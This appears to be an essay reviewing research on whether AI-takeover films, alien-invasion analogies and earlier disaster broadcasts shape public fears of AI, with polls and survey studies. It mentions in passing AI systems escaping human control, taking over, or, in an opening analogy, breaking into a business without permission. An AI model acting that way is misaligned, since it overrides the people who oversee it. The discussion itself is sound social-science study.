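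A more accurate alien message would account for all these objections. In this version, several rival companies have found a way to bring aliens to Earth, a few at a time. Each group is cleverer than the last, and all of them have read everything on the internet before they arrive. The aliens are extremely useful, and the companies charge for their help. Some of the aliens have already broken into a business they had been told nothing about. People in this story would have as much reason to prepare as those in Russell's, but they would probably start by asking who had given the companies permission and whether to let in the next group.

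### Does the word "alien" change minds?

Experiments have tested whether other comparisons affect what people think of AI. Anthis and colleagues describe studies in which researchers introduced a chatbot to users as something else, such as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, and measured how warm and competent the users found it. Their examples don't include an alien. Ratings of warmth and competence also differ from the opinions that Hinton and Russell hope to change, such as how likely people think a takeover is and what they want governments to do about it.

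Researchers could easily test the comparison's effect by giving half of a large random sample Hinton's original warning and the other half the same warning with "alien beings" changed to "very capable software". They could ask everyone how likely an AI takeover is, who would be to blame for one and whether governments should slow AI down. The word "alien" might make readers more afraid, but it might also make the subject seem like fantasy, as Schwarzenegger's films did for the participant in the focus group on medical AI. The question about blame would test Rehak's objection, since readers could become more frightened of AI and less inclined to hold its makers responsible.

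## Did earlier stories of invasion and disaster change public fears?

People made claims about how invasion stories affect the public long before AI was a concern. The most famous is that a 1938 radio play about Martians threw the United States into a panic.

### The Martians on the radio

On the evening of 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, much of it in the form of news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. In the traditional account, many people who tuned in late missed the announcement that it was a play, and some fled their homes or took refuge in churches. EBSCO's *Welles Broadcasts The War of the Worlds* gives the usual figures of about six million listeners, about one million of whom believed it.

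Figures of this size come from *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. He estimated that six million people had heard the play and that it had frightened at least a million of them. Communication textbooks often cite his book as a relic of the belief that the media could put ideas straight into people's heads.

*Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archives to reconstruct how Cantril's book came about. Frank Stanton, a young CBS executive, wrote a questionnaire on the night of the broadcast, and interviewers were using it the next morning. During November, Herta Herzog of a Princeton radio research project interviewed frightened listeners at length. The project had overspent and published little, and its director, Paul Lazarsfeld, hoped a study of the panic would help renew its grant. He and Cantril then fought for more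 than a year over the credit. Cantril won, and according to Pooley and Socolow, he insisted on a dramatic style and exaggerated the extent of the panic.

Cantril's interviews can help explain why people panicked, but not how many did. His team interviewed 135 people in depth, all from the New Jersey area, where the Martians were supposed to have landed, and chose more than 100 of them because the play had upset them. For his totals, Cantril relied heavily on a poll that George Gallup's institute took about six weeks later. By then newspapers had widely reported the panic, so some people may have "remembered" hearing a broadcast they had missed.

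Only 2% of the people questioned by the ratings service C.E. Hooper on the night of the broadcast were listening to Welles, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. If that share held for the whole population, his audience was about 2.6 million, less than half of Cantril's figure. Stanton later recalled that most people had not heard the play and that those who had took it as a prank. He was not neutral, since he had expected people to accuse CBS of stirring up the population, and the network never published his survey. But Hooper had no obvious reason to understate Welles's audience.

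In an article for Slate, summarised in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*, Pooley and Socolow blamed the story of a national panic on newspapers, which saw radio as a rival and had a motive to make it look dangerous. A. Brad Schwartz, who read hundreds of letters from listeners for his book *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), also found that the panic was exaggerated. The Daily Beast's review of the book, *The ‘War of the Worlds’ Panic Is a Myth* (2015), concludes that Welles scared very few people. But some people did believe the Martians had come. Schwartz opens with a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape.

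Socolow, in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*, accepts that callers jammed telephone lines in New York and a few other cities, but thinks nearly all the alarm ended with the programme. The well-known photograph of a farmer waiting for the aliens with a gun was staged for *Life* magazine. The jammed lines are not clear evidence of panic, because it is sensible to ring a newspaper to ask whether Martians have landed. Herzog called this "checking up", and it became the main theme of Cantril's book, the study that made the panic famous. The book found that the broadcast affected people very differently, and argued that listeners with more "critical ability" were better at finding out that the invasion was fictional.

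Even if Welles's 1938 broadcast did cause a panic, we could learn little from it about the effects of takeover films. The frightened listeners thought they were hearing the news, whereas people who watch *The Terminator* know it is a story. A closer modern equivalent would be a convincing fake news report that an AI system had seized a power station.

### *The Day After* and nuclear war

By the 1980s researchers could plan their studies before a broadcast. On 20 November 1983 the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. According to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched, including more than half of American adults. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped both superpowers from adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and hoped for a surge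 of support. The publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and members of an anti-nuclear doctors' group kept the next day free to help distraught viewers.

The film upset some viewers, and a few left the room during the attack, but the hotlines received few calls. "We anticipated a panic," said one operator, who thought people had reacted thoughtfully instead.

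For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film *The Day After* was broadcast that same evening. They found that the film did not transform people's views on weapons or nuclear war. The one surprise was that it seemed to help President Reagan, even though many of its admirers opposed his policies.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports a household survey conducted two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower and felt less able to help prevent it. They were also more likely to say that they intended to act against it, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen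 the film, apparently because the weeks of argument in newspapers and on television had reached them too.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the work of dozens of researchers who studied *The Day After*. The clearest effect was on attention, and it faded after several weeks. People also came to expect fewer survivors of a nuclear war and less food, medical care and shelter. Some studies found stronger emotions, which lasted at least a couple of weeks. But no study, classroom or national, found any effect on the nuclear policies people favoured. Fiske also reported no change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was or in their sense of political power. Schofield and Pavelchak's later paper contradicts her on both points, so those questions remain open.

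Support for a mutual nuclear freeze had little room to grow, since 77% of Americans already favoured one. The film also took no explicit position on how to prevent a war, so Reagan could agree that nuclear war would be horrible, "which is why we're doing what we're doing". Overpeck describes a television news programme's interviews with two families about the film. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would wake people up, while the Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda to make Americans disarm. Both families saw the film as an argument against deterrence, and it confirmed what each already believed.

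*The Day After* did not start a lasting rise in the expectation of nuclear war either. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) averaged the answers to 44 American poll questions by year. The share of people who thought a nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked at about 40% in 1982, was 39% in 1983 and had fallen to 22.5% by 1991. The film came out too late in 1983 to have much influence on that year's average, and the questions varied in wording. But a lasting increase in fear should have raised the later figures, and they fell as relations between the superpowers improved.

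ABC's 1987 series *Amerika* was closer to an invasion story. It showed the United States under Soviet occupation, with the troops under a United Nations flag, which alarmed the UN. Before it aired, 49% of an American sample thought the UN was doing a good job. When researchers questioned people from the sample again afterwards, 50% thought so, according to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank.

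Averages like these can miss an effect on one important person. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", and Overpeck reports that Reagan ordered faster research into missile defences. However, he kept sending new missiles to Europe, and a politician's memoir is weak evidence of what changed his mind.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* and climate change

Roland Emmerich, the director of *Independence Day*, also made *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. Some climate scientists feared that the film would make their subject look ridiculous, while some environmental groups hoped it would win people over.

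Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale University's programme on climate communication, surveyed Americans a week before the film *The Day After Tomorrow* opened and again about a month later. His paper *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) explains that the second survey included extra viewers so that he could compare them with non-viewers. He found that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to expect a new ice age and more supportive of climate policies. In a later essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have "social impact at scale".

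That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but viewers had chosen to see a film about climate change, and many may have been worried already. The blog Big Think notes that this happened with other films of the time. *The Passion of the Christ*, for example, attracted mainly people who were already religious and strengthened their beliefs.

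The film's effect on the country as a whole was small even if it caused the entire difference. About 10% of Americans saw it, so an 11-point rise among them would raise the national figure by only 1.1 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and could not detect that. *The Day After* reached half of all adults, so an effect of the same size would have moved national opinion by five or six points, which a good survey could detect.

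European researchers questioned people at the cinema, so they did not have to compare viewers with non-viewers. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, surveyed 1,118 people in six German cities before and after they saw the film. Afterwards, respondents were more willing to act and to ask for political action, but they thought climate change was less probable. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 300 filmgoers in Norwich, England, before and after the film. Concern rose, but belief that climate change would cause extreme events fell. A team from Cambridge compared some people on their way in with others on their way out. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that those leaving would spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing emissions but understood the science less well.

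All four studies found more concern or more willingness to act, but their results on belief differed. Belief was higher among American viewers than non-viewers, but it fell among German filmgoers. Germans may have been more convinced to begin with, and the sudden ice age may have confused them because they had learned to expect gradual warming. The studies' different methods could also explain the discrepancy. Prior interest in the subject could account for at least part of the gap between American viewers and non-viewers, but not for a change in the same Germans' answers.

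None of this establishes a lasting effect. Leiserowitz mentions a third survey after four months but doesn't give its result. He and a colleague also measured visits to websites about global warming, which rose from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. As with *The Day After*, the extra attention began with the publicity and ended within weeks.

### Dystopias and political violence

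Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, stories set in a cruel future society. Some participants read part of a popular dystopian novel and watched scenes from the film version. One of the stories was *The Hunger Games*, in which a government makes children fight to the death on television. For comparison, other participants were shown nothing, violent scenes from ordinary action films, or news footage of protests in Thailand.

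The dystopian stories made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified. Neither the action scenes nor the news footage had this effect, so violence alone does not seem to explain it. The plot may matter more, because the audience of *The Hunger Games* is meant to support a just rebellion. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in government or people's belief that they could influence politics, which are effects that critics of gloomy fiction usually expect.

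Unlike *The Day After*, these stories changed a political attitude. But approving of rebellion in general is very different from changing one's mind about a policy that politicians have debated for years. The effect may also have faded as quickly as the attention that followed the other films.

### What these studies mean for claims about AI films

The best-supported effects of these stories are on what people think about and what they picture, at least for a few weeks. A burst of newspaper articles or a lot of talk about killer robots is therefore not enough to show that a new film has turned the public against AI. *The Day After* drew far more press coverage and discussion than most films do, but opinion on nuclear policy did not change.

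A film's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of other events at the time. In September 1983, two months before *The Day After*, the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and by November the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Comparing a survey taken two weeks before the film with one taken afterwards would also pick up reactions to any such news in between. News of real AI incidents would cause the same problem for a study of an AI film. Researchers could not simply use non-viewers as a comparison either, because publicity for a successful film reaches people who never see it.

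A study that finds no effect is also easy to overinterpret, because most adults already know such stories. A study of the latest film measures only what one more story adds, much as a study of a single cigarette would miss most of the harm of smoking. If takeover stories have shaped people's expectations slowly since childhood, a survey on a film's opening weekend would probably not detect that influence.

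## What do people expect of AI, and how far do films supply the picture?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI threatening humanity's survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned about this and another 35% somewhat concerned. The poll was taken at a tense time. The attack on Hugging Face had happened about two months earlier, and on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and written that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

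Many people also expect humans to lose control of AI. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, cited by SmarterArticles, 63% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least one in ten thought the first likely but not the second.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This reflects what people want rather than what they expect, since someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe today could give the same answer.

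### How the question changes the answer

Far fewer people say extinction is likely when the pollster asks differently. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

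| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
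| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | Likelihood that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | Voters' two top issues | 6% chose AI |

The dates account for some of these differences, but the wording probably matters too. "Concerned" is ambiguous, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may still be very concerned about it. A threat to survival is also less severe than extinction, and "could" is a weaker claim than "will".

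Other changes of wording make little difference. After its first poll in 2023, YouGov ran a second with 1,000 people to see whether earlier questions had frightened respondents. The first poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. The second left that phrase out and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned.

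In the second poll, however, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general when asked early on, before anyone had mentioned a cause. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, which is inconsistent because anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the end of the human race in general. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had made the same mistake. A pollster who names AI as a cause therefore raises concern just by giving people something to picture.

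### AI and alien invasion on one list

YouGov's second poll in 2023 included AI and alien invasion among nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Alien invasion came last, with 25% of respondents at least somewhat concerned about it. The same share thought aliens were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

Alien invasions are common in Hollywood films too, so if familiarity from films were enough to make people afraid, the two figures would probably be closer. Most people evidently distinguish between a threat they know only from stories and one they also read about in the news. But a quarter of the population is a lot of people to fear aliens, and some of them may just worry easily or tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. One person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes.

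Young people were also much more likely to be concerned about both AI and aliens. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, whereas the two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons. If each takeover film people saw made them a little more afraid, older people should be more afraid than the young, because they have had decades longer to watch such films.

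AI ranks lower when people have to choose among possible threats. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three things most likely to cause human extinction, and the most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

### Jobs, privacy and misinformation

More people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect it to take over. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a faster rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Its respondents could also answer that AI would not make much difference.

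Americans also worry more about privacy and misinformation than about extinction. In an early-2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, but only 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI mostly hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped.

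People who worry about AI doing deliberate harm tend to picture a human behind it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This suggests that takeover films have not crowded out every other worry. They may have added one fear to those people would have had anyway.

Of the 1,099 adults YouGov (2026) surveyed in the spring, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Respondents also had modest expectations of AI's abilities. Only 14% thought that in a decade AI would be better than professionals at running a business, and 28% thought it would be better at scientific research. For creating software, 37% thought so, barely more than the 34% who thought AI was already better.

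These modest expectations are hard to reconcile with the fear of extinction. The researchers argue that AI becomes dangerous because it gets better than people at planning, persuasion and computing. Someone who doubts that AI will ever run a business well, but still expects it to destroy humanity, must be imagining some other way it could happen. The pollsters did not ask about this, but it could be a person misusing AI, or a machine with access to missiles, as in *The Terminator* and *Colossus*.

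### Concern since ChatGPT

Concern about extinction from AI fell and later rose after YouGov began measuring it in April 2023. YouGov has no measurement from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share of people who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported at the time that concern rose between March and the middle of 2025.

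Much of the later increase was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Films are a poor explanation for this difference, since both groups grew up with *The Terminator*. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a likelier one, because people often take their views on an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. He has not persuaded his whole party, though. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly.

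People who use AI every day are almost as likely to worry about it as Americans overall. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users are worried, compared with half of all Americans.

### Other countries, and Japan's friendly robots

Americans are unusually anxious about AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Hollywood films are popular in all three countries, so films alone cannot explain the difference.

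Japan is the usual example of a country with different stories. Its best-known fictional robots include Astro Boy, a heroic child whom Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s, and Doraemon, a cat who helps a hapless schoolboy. According to a popular theory, the Japanese like robots because they grew up with these characters, while Americans grew up with killer robots.

The theory assumes that the Japanese like robots more, and the evidence for this is weak. In a 2007 study, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they hardly represented their countries. But a 2009 study by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, which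 tested how quickly staff at a Japanese and an American university associated words and pictures, found that both groups linked weapons with robots more readily than with humans.

More recent international surveys by the polling company Ipsos do find the Japanese among the least nervous about AI products. But they are not especially excited about these products either, which looks more like indifference than affection. Japanese fiction also has plenty of menacing machines, and nobody seems to have compared their number with that of the friendly ones. Even if the Japanese were fonder of robots, decades of experience with factory robots and an ageing population's need for workers could explain it just as well as Astro Boy.

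### Sixty students in Budapest

Pollsters measure how worried people are, but seldom ask what they are picturing. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which, as he remembered it, the robots came back and killed everybody. "People relate to that," he said. He remembered the general idea but not the plot, in which one robot comes back to kill one woman and fails.

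Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how people use such half-remembered films. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, leaving out anyone who studied science or engineering or worked in IT. They interviewed 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

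The interviewers first asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, and about a third used a title as shorthand for a whole future. One, asked about a distant bad future, answered, "Like the Matrix!" Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. Some students had picked up the plots from internet jokes or from friends. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

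Few of the students expected what they described to happen. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while nearly everyone else thought the films had exaggerated something that might be a real problem. The students typically put the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away. They thought a moderately good future, in which robots help around the house, was much more achievable.

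On this evidence, the films do not simply persuade people that a takeover is coming. They may even reassure people about the present, if a takeover seems like a problem for their great-grandchildren. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on distant threats. But they did not ask the students which policies they supported, so this effect remains a plausible guess. It is also unclear whether the students would still say "100 years or more" after the attack on Hugging Face.

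A few students found the films so relentlessly negative about AI that their opinion of it improved. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect, and add that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. A campaigner who illustrates a warning with a metal skeleton could fail to convince such people.

In the first set of interviews, in 2021 and 2022, many of the students had never used advanced AI, and several did not count assistants such as Siri as AI. By the second set, in late 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought the films looked less far-fetched now that a machine could hold a conversation, while others thought that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerated. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that personal experience had partly displaced science fiction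 as a source of the students' ideas about AI. The two groups consisted of different people, so chance differences between them may have contributed, but the change is large and is what one would expect.

### The imagination gap

The students' bad futures had plots, while their good futures were more like wish lists. One student described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, followed by a robot dictatorship and small surviving settlements. He added that this was probably from a film whose title he couldn't remember. In a good future, one student said, "Healthcare and education would be much better," and every country would have more security. Others imagined robots that washed the dishes, or a house that obeyed spoken commands.

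Vicsek and Pinter say that people can describe bad futures with AI more easily and in more detail than good ones, and call this the AI futures imagination gap. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Fewer said the good one was, and some of them seemed to mean that they preferred it.

The students' good futures were also much closer to the present than their bad ones, which overturned society. The good futures mostly made housework easier, and hardly anyone described a society that organised its work or politics differently. Of the four hopes that Cave and Dihal found in stories about AI, ease was by far the most common among the students.

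Vicsek and Pinter think the gap exists because science fiction has ready-made plots for disaster and few for success. The students' references support this. When they described good futures, they drew on gadgets, the news and their own experience, and named only a handful of films, including *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. All three are odd examples of a happy future, since *Star Wars* takes place during a war, the rich in *Elysium* have left everyone else on a ruined Earth, and *Her* ends with the AI leaving. Some students were remembering the pleasant part of a film before the trouble starts.

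This also helps explain why the gap can exist even though friendly machines are about as common in films as hostile ones. A viewer can be very fond of a robot character like R2-D2 without learning anything about how people and intelligent machines might live well together in the future.

But the interviews cannot establish that films cause the gap. Any happy future may be harder to describe in detail, because happiness consists partly of things not going wrong. One student made nearly this point when he said the negative version had more potential for drama. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to imagine good and bad futures for something that rarely appears in science fiction, such as farming or dentistry. If the bad futures were again more vivid, films would not be the whole explanation.

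The sample also limits the findings. A study of sixty students in one capital city can show how some people use films to think about AI, but not how common this is among Hungarians or anyone else. Young people have probably seen more dystopian stories than their grandparents, and educated people may be less afraid of AI. The students' country may matter less than expected, since they mentioned no Hungarian science fiction and drew almost entirely on Western, mainly American, films.

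### Should there be more hopeful stories?

Some of the students wanted stories about futures worth having. One said that without positive utopias people would "just keep going blindly" and adapt to whatever technology came next. Vicsek and Pinter agree, and argue that a public that can describe only disasters will discuss only how to prevent them and have little to say about which good outcomes it would prefer.

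One remedy is to commission positive stories. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, has run worldbuilding contests in which entrants write short stories set in a plausible and positive 2045, after humanity has avoided its major crises. Because 2045 is so near, writers have to explain how the world changed between now and then, which they could skip in a story set in a distant galaxy.

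Vicsek and Pinter put more weight on backcasting, a planning method that does not rely on fiction writers. A group agrees on a future it would like, then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. Suppose a town wanted AI to give its doctors more time with patients. The group would first describe an ordinary appointment in 2045, then ask what the clinic would need to change by 2035, and finally decide what the town should do next year. In one such exercise, AI experts described a vision they called "entangled AI", in which the technology was closely tied to well-being, nature and justice. This vision is still abstract, which suggests that experts also find good futures hard to describe.

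Researchers disagree about which stories about AI are missing. Chubb, Reed and Cowling, who interviewed experts, want more realistic ones. These would correct false impressions of the technology, but a realistic story about a loan-approval system may not give anyone a future to hope for. Vicsek and Pinter, who discuss those interviews, want more ambitious stories, in the form of self-critical utopias.

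There are good reasons to doubt that fiction should have this duty. Stories need conflict, as several students pointed out, and a writer who must keep the machines well-behaved loses an obvious source of it. Iain M. Banks did without that source in his Culture novels, but he set much of the action at the civilisation's edges, where it meets less happy societies. Dystopias are also useful. A reader of Forster's *The Machine Stops* may learn to notice dependence early, while a cheerful story could make the same reader less watchful.

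Hopeful stories can also serve particular interests. An AI company, for example, would gain from films in which its products cure diseases without putting anyone out of work. Vicsek and Pinter warn that positive visions can whitewash technology firms' plans, and that a future described as good for all humanity may mainly benefit wealthy people in rich countries. They want poorer and less powerful groups to help write several competing visions.

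Reaching the public may be the hardest part. Backcasting happens mostly in expert workshops, and few people read the winning entries of a writing contest. *The Terminator* reached even a student who had never watched it, but no hopeful story about AI seems to have spread as widely.

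## Does watching science fiction change what people think of AI?

The students in Budapest took their worst imagined futures from films, but few expected them to come true. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to find out whether science fiction changes people's opinions of AI as well as what they imagine. Most of these studies date from before ChatGPT, when many people knew AI only through smart speakers or films. Films were more likely to be people's main source of ideas about AI then than they are now.

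### Where people get their ideas about AI

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, using quotas to match the census for age, education and gender. When asked to tick everything that AI can do, 228 of them (19%) ticked "take over the world", far fewer than the 624 who ticked "replace human jobs". About as many said they got their information about AI from entertainment (560) as from the news (572).

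People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than anyone else to think AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to think it could replace jobs or spy on people, but so were those who named the news. Both questions allowed several answers, so these links may partly reflect some people ticking more boxes than others. The result also depends on people knowing where their ideas came from. Someone who had absorbed a film second-hand, as some of the Budapest students had, might not tick "entertainment".

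*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey from the same spring, which asked 1,936 American adults to say in their own words what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, and 35 people (under 2%) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Nearly half gave a general answer about technology, most often "robots", and some of them may have been picturing a film robot. Only 56 people (3%) mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world.

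Most of the students in Budapest brought up science fiction unprompted. Age and country may explain some of the difference, but so may the task, since people seem to draw on films when they need a plot. The students had to describe a whole future, while the Americans had one text box to fill and often typed a single word.

People who mentioned science fiction also supported AI about as much as those who didn't. Brewer and colleagues scored support from 0 to 4 by combining answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. By contrast, people who used a Pandora's box frame scored about a quarter of a point lower than otherwise similar people, and those who used a social progress frame scored about 0.4 points higher.

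In a University of Delaware survey, science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI. When the researchers adjusted for education, income, politics, religion, deference to scientists and how much people followed and discussed technology, the link became too weak to tell from chance. The original link was probably due in part to the kind of people who watch science fiction.

### Do people who find the films realistic believe in a takeover?

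People don't necessarily believe the films they watch. Nader and colleagues also asked whether entertainment media portray AI realistically. Of the people they surveyed, 455 agreed, 175 disagreed and the rest did neither. The percentages below come from the counts they published. The last two rows leave out people who were neutral about the belief itself.

| Belief about AI | Found portrayals realistic | Found them unrealistic |
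|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |

The first row seems to show that people who find the films realistic are more likely to expect a takeover. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 ticked "take over the world", compared with 33 of the 175 in the other group. The odds of ticking it were therefore about 1.3 times as high in the first group. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of .005 for this difference, which would mean that if the two groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur by chance in only one of every 200 surveys.

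The reported p-value of .005 does not match the published counts. A standard chi-square test on those four counts gives about .19, so chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. The researchers may have included the people who neither agreed nor disagreed about realism. Subtracting the published groups from the totals leaves about 592 such people, of whom 87 (15%) ticked "take over the world". A test on all three groups gives about .001, which doesn't match the reported value either. The paper also states that the researchers ran no such tests on tick-all-that-apply questions, though the takeover answer came from one.

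Including the undecided would not support the idea either. They were the least likely to tick "take over the world", less likely even than people who found the films unrealistic. They were also the least likely to tick jobs or surveillance, so they probably ticked fewer boxes overall. The other four rows of the table pass the plain test, but the takeover row is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Even a solid link would not show which belief came first, because someone who already expects a takeover has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. People who thought films in general were realistic may also not have been thinking of takeover stories. When the survey asked about individual titles, 57% called *Black Mirror* realistic and 54% said the same of *Her*, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*.

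People who trusted the films were more cheerful about AI, which may be the most surprising result in the table (last row). They were possibly thinking of the helpful machines. When asked which images AI brought to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

Nader and colleagues had earlier shown clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at their university. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic, and that person thought the films had the details wrong. The participant thought a real disaster would come from an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and burned up the world by accident while trying to improve some product. This scenario is closer to the researchers' argument for loss of control than to Skynet.

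### Viewers questioned twice

Brewer and colleagues surveyed people in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that September and October. Among people who had supported AI equally in March, those who watched a lot of science fiction had not changed their minds any more than those who watched little. But support rose by about 0.3 points more among people who followed technology news nearly every day than among those who rarely did.

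Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. This is called an interaction, meaning the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicted for the autumn, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Never watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
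| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Among people who ignored technology news, viewers and non-viewers ended up with almost the same scores. Among those who followed it closely, viewers ended up more than half a point higher than non-viewers. Brewer and colleagues think people learned from the news which films to take seriously. They checked 114 news stories about AI from the months between the two interviews and found a social progress frame in 55% and a Pandora's box frame in 33%. In April 2020, for example, CBS described doctors and "hi-tech wizards" using AI against the coronavirus. A viewer who saw a lot of such coverage might expect future AI to be more like Data than Skynet.

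By contrast, viewers who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues scored nearly a full point lower than viewers who never did. The researchers suggest that people mostly discuss the frightening films, because menacing machines make better conversation than helpful ones. This is plausible, but the study didn't record what people discussed.

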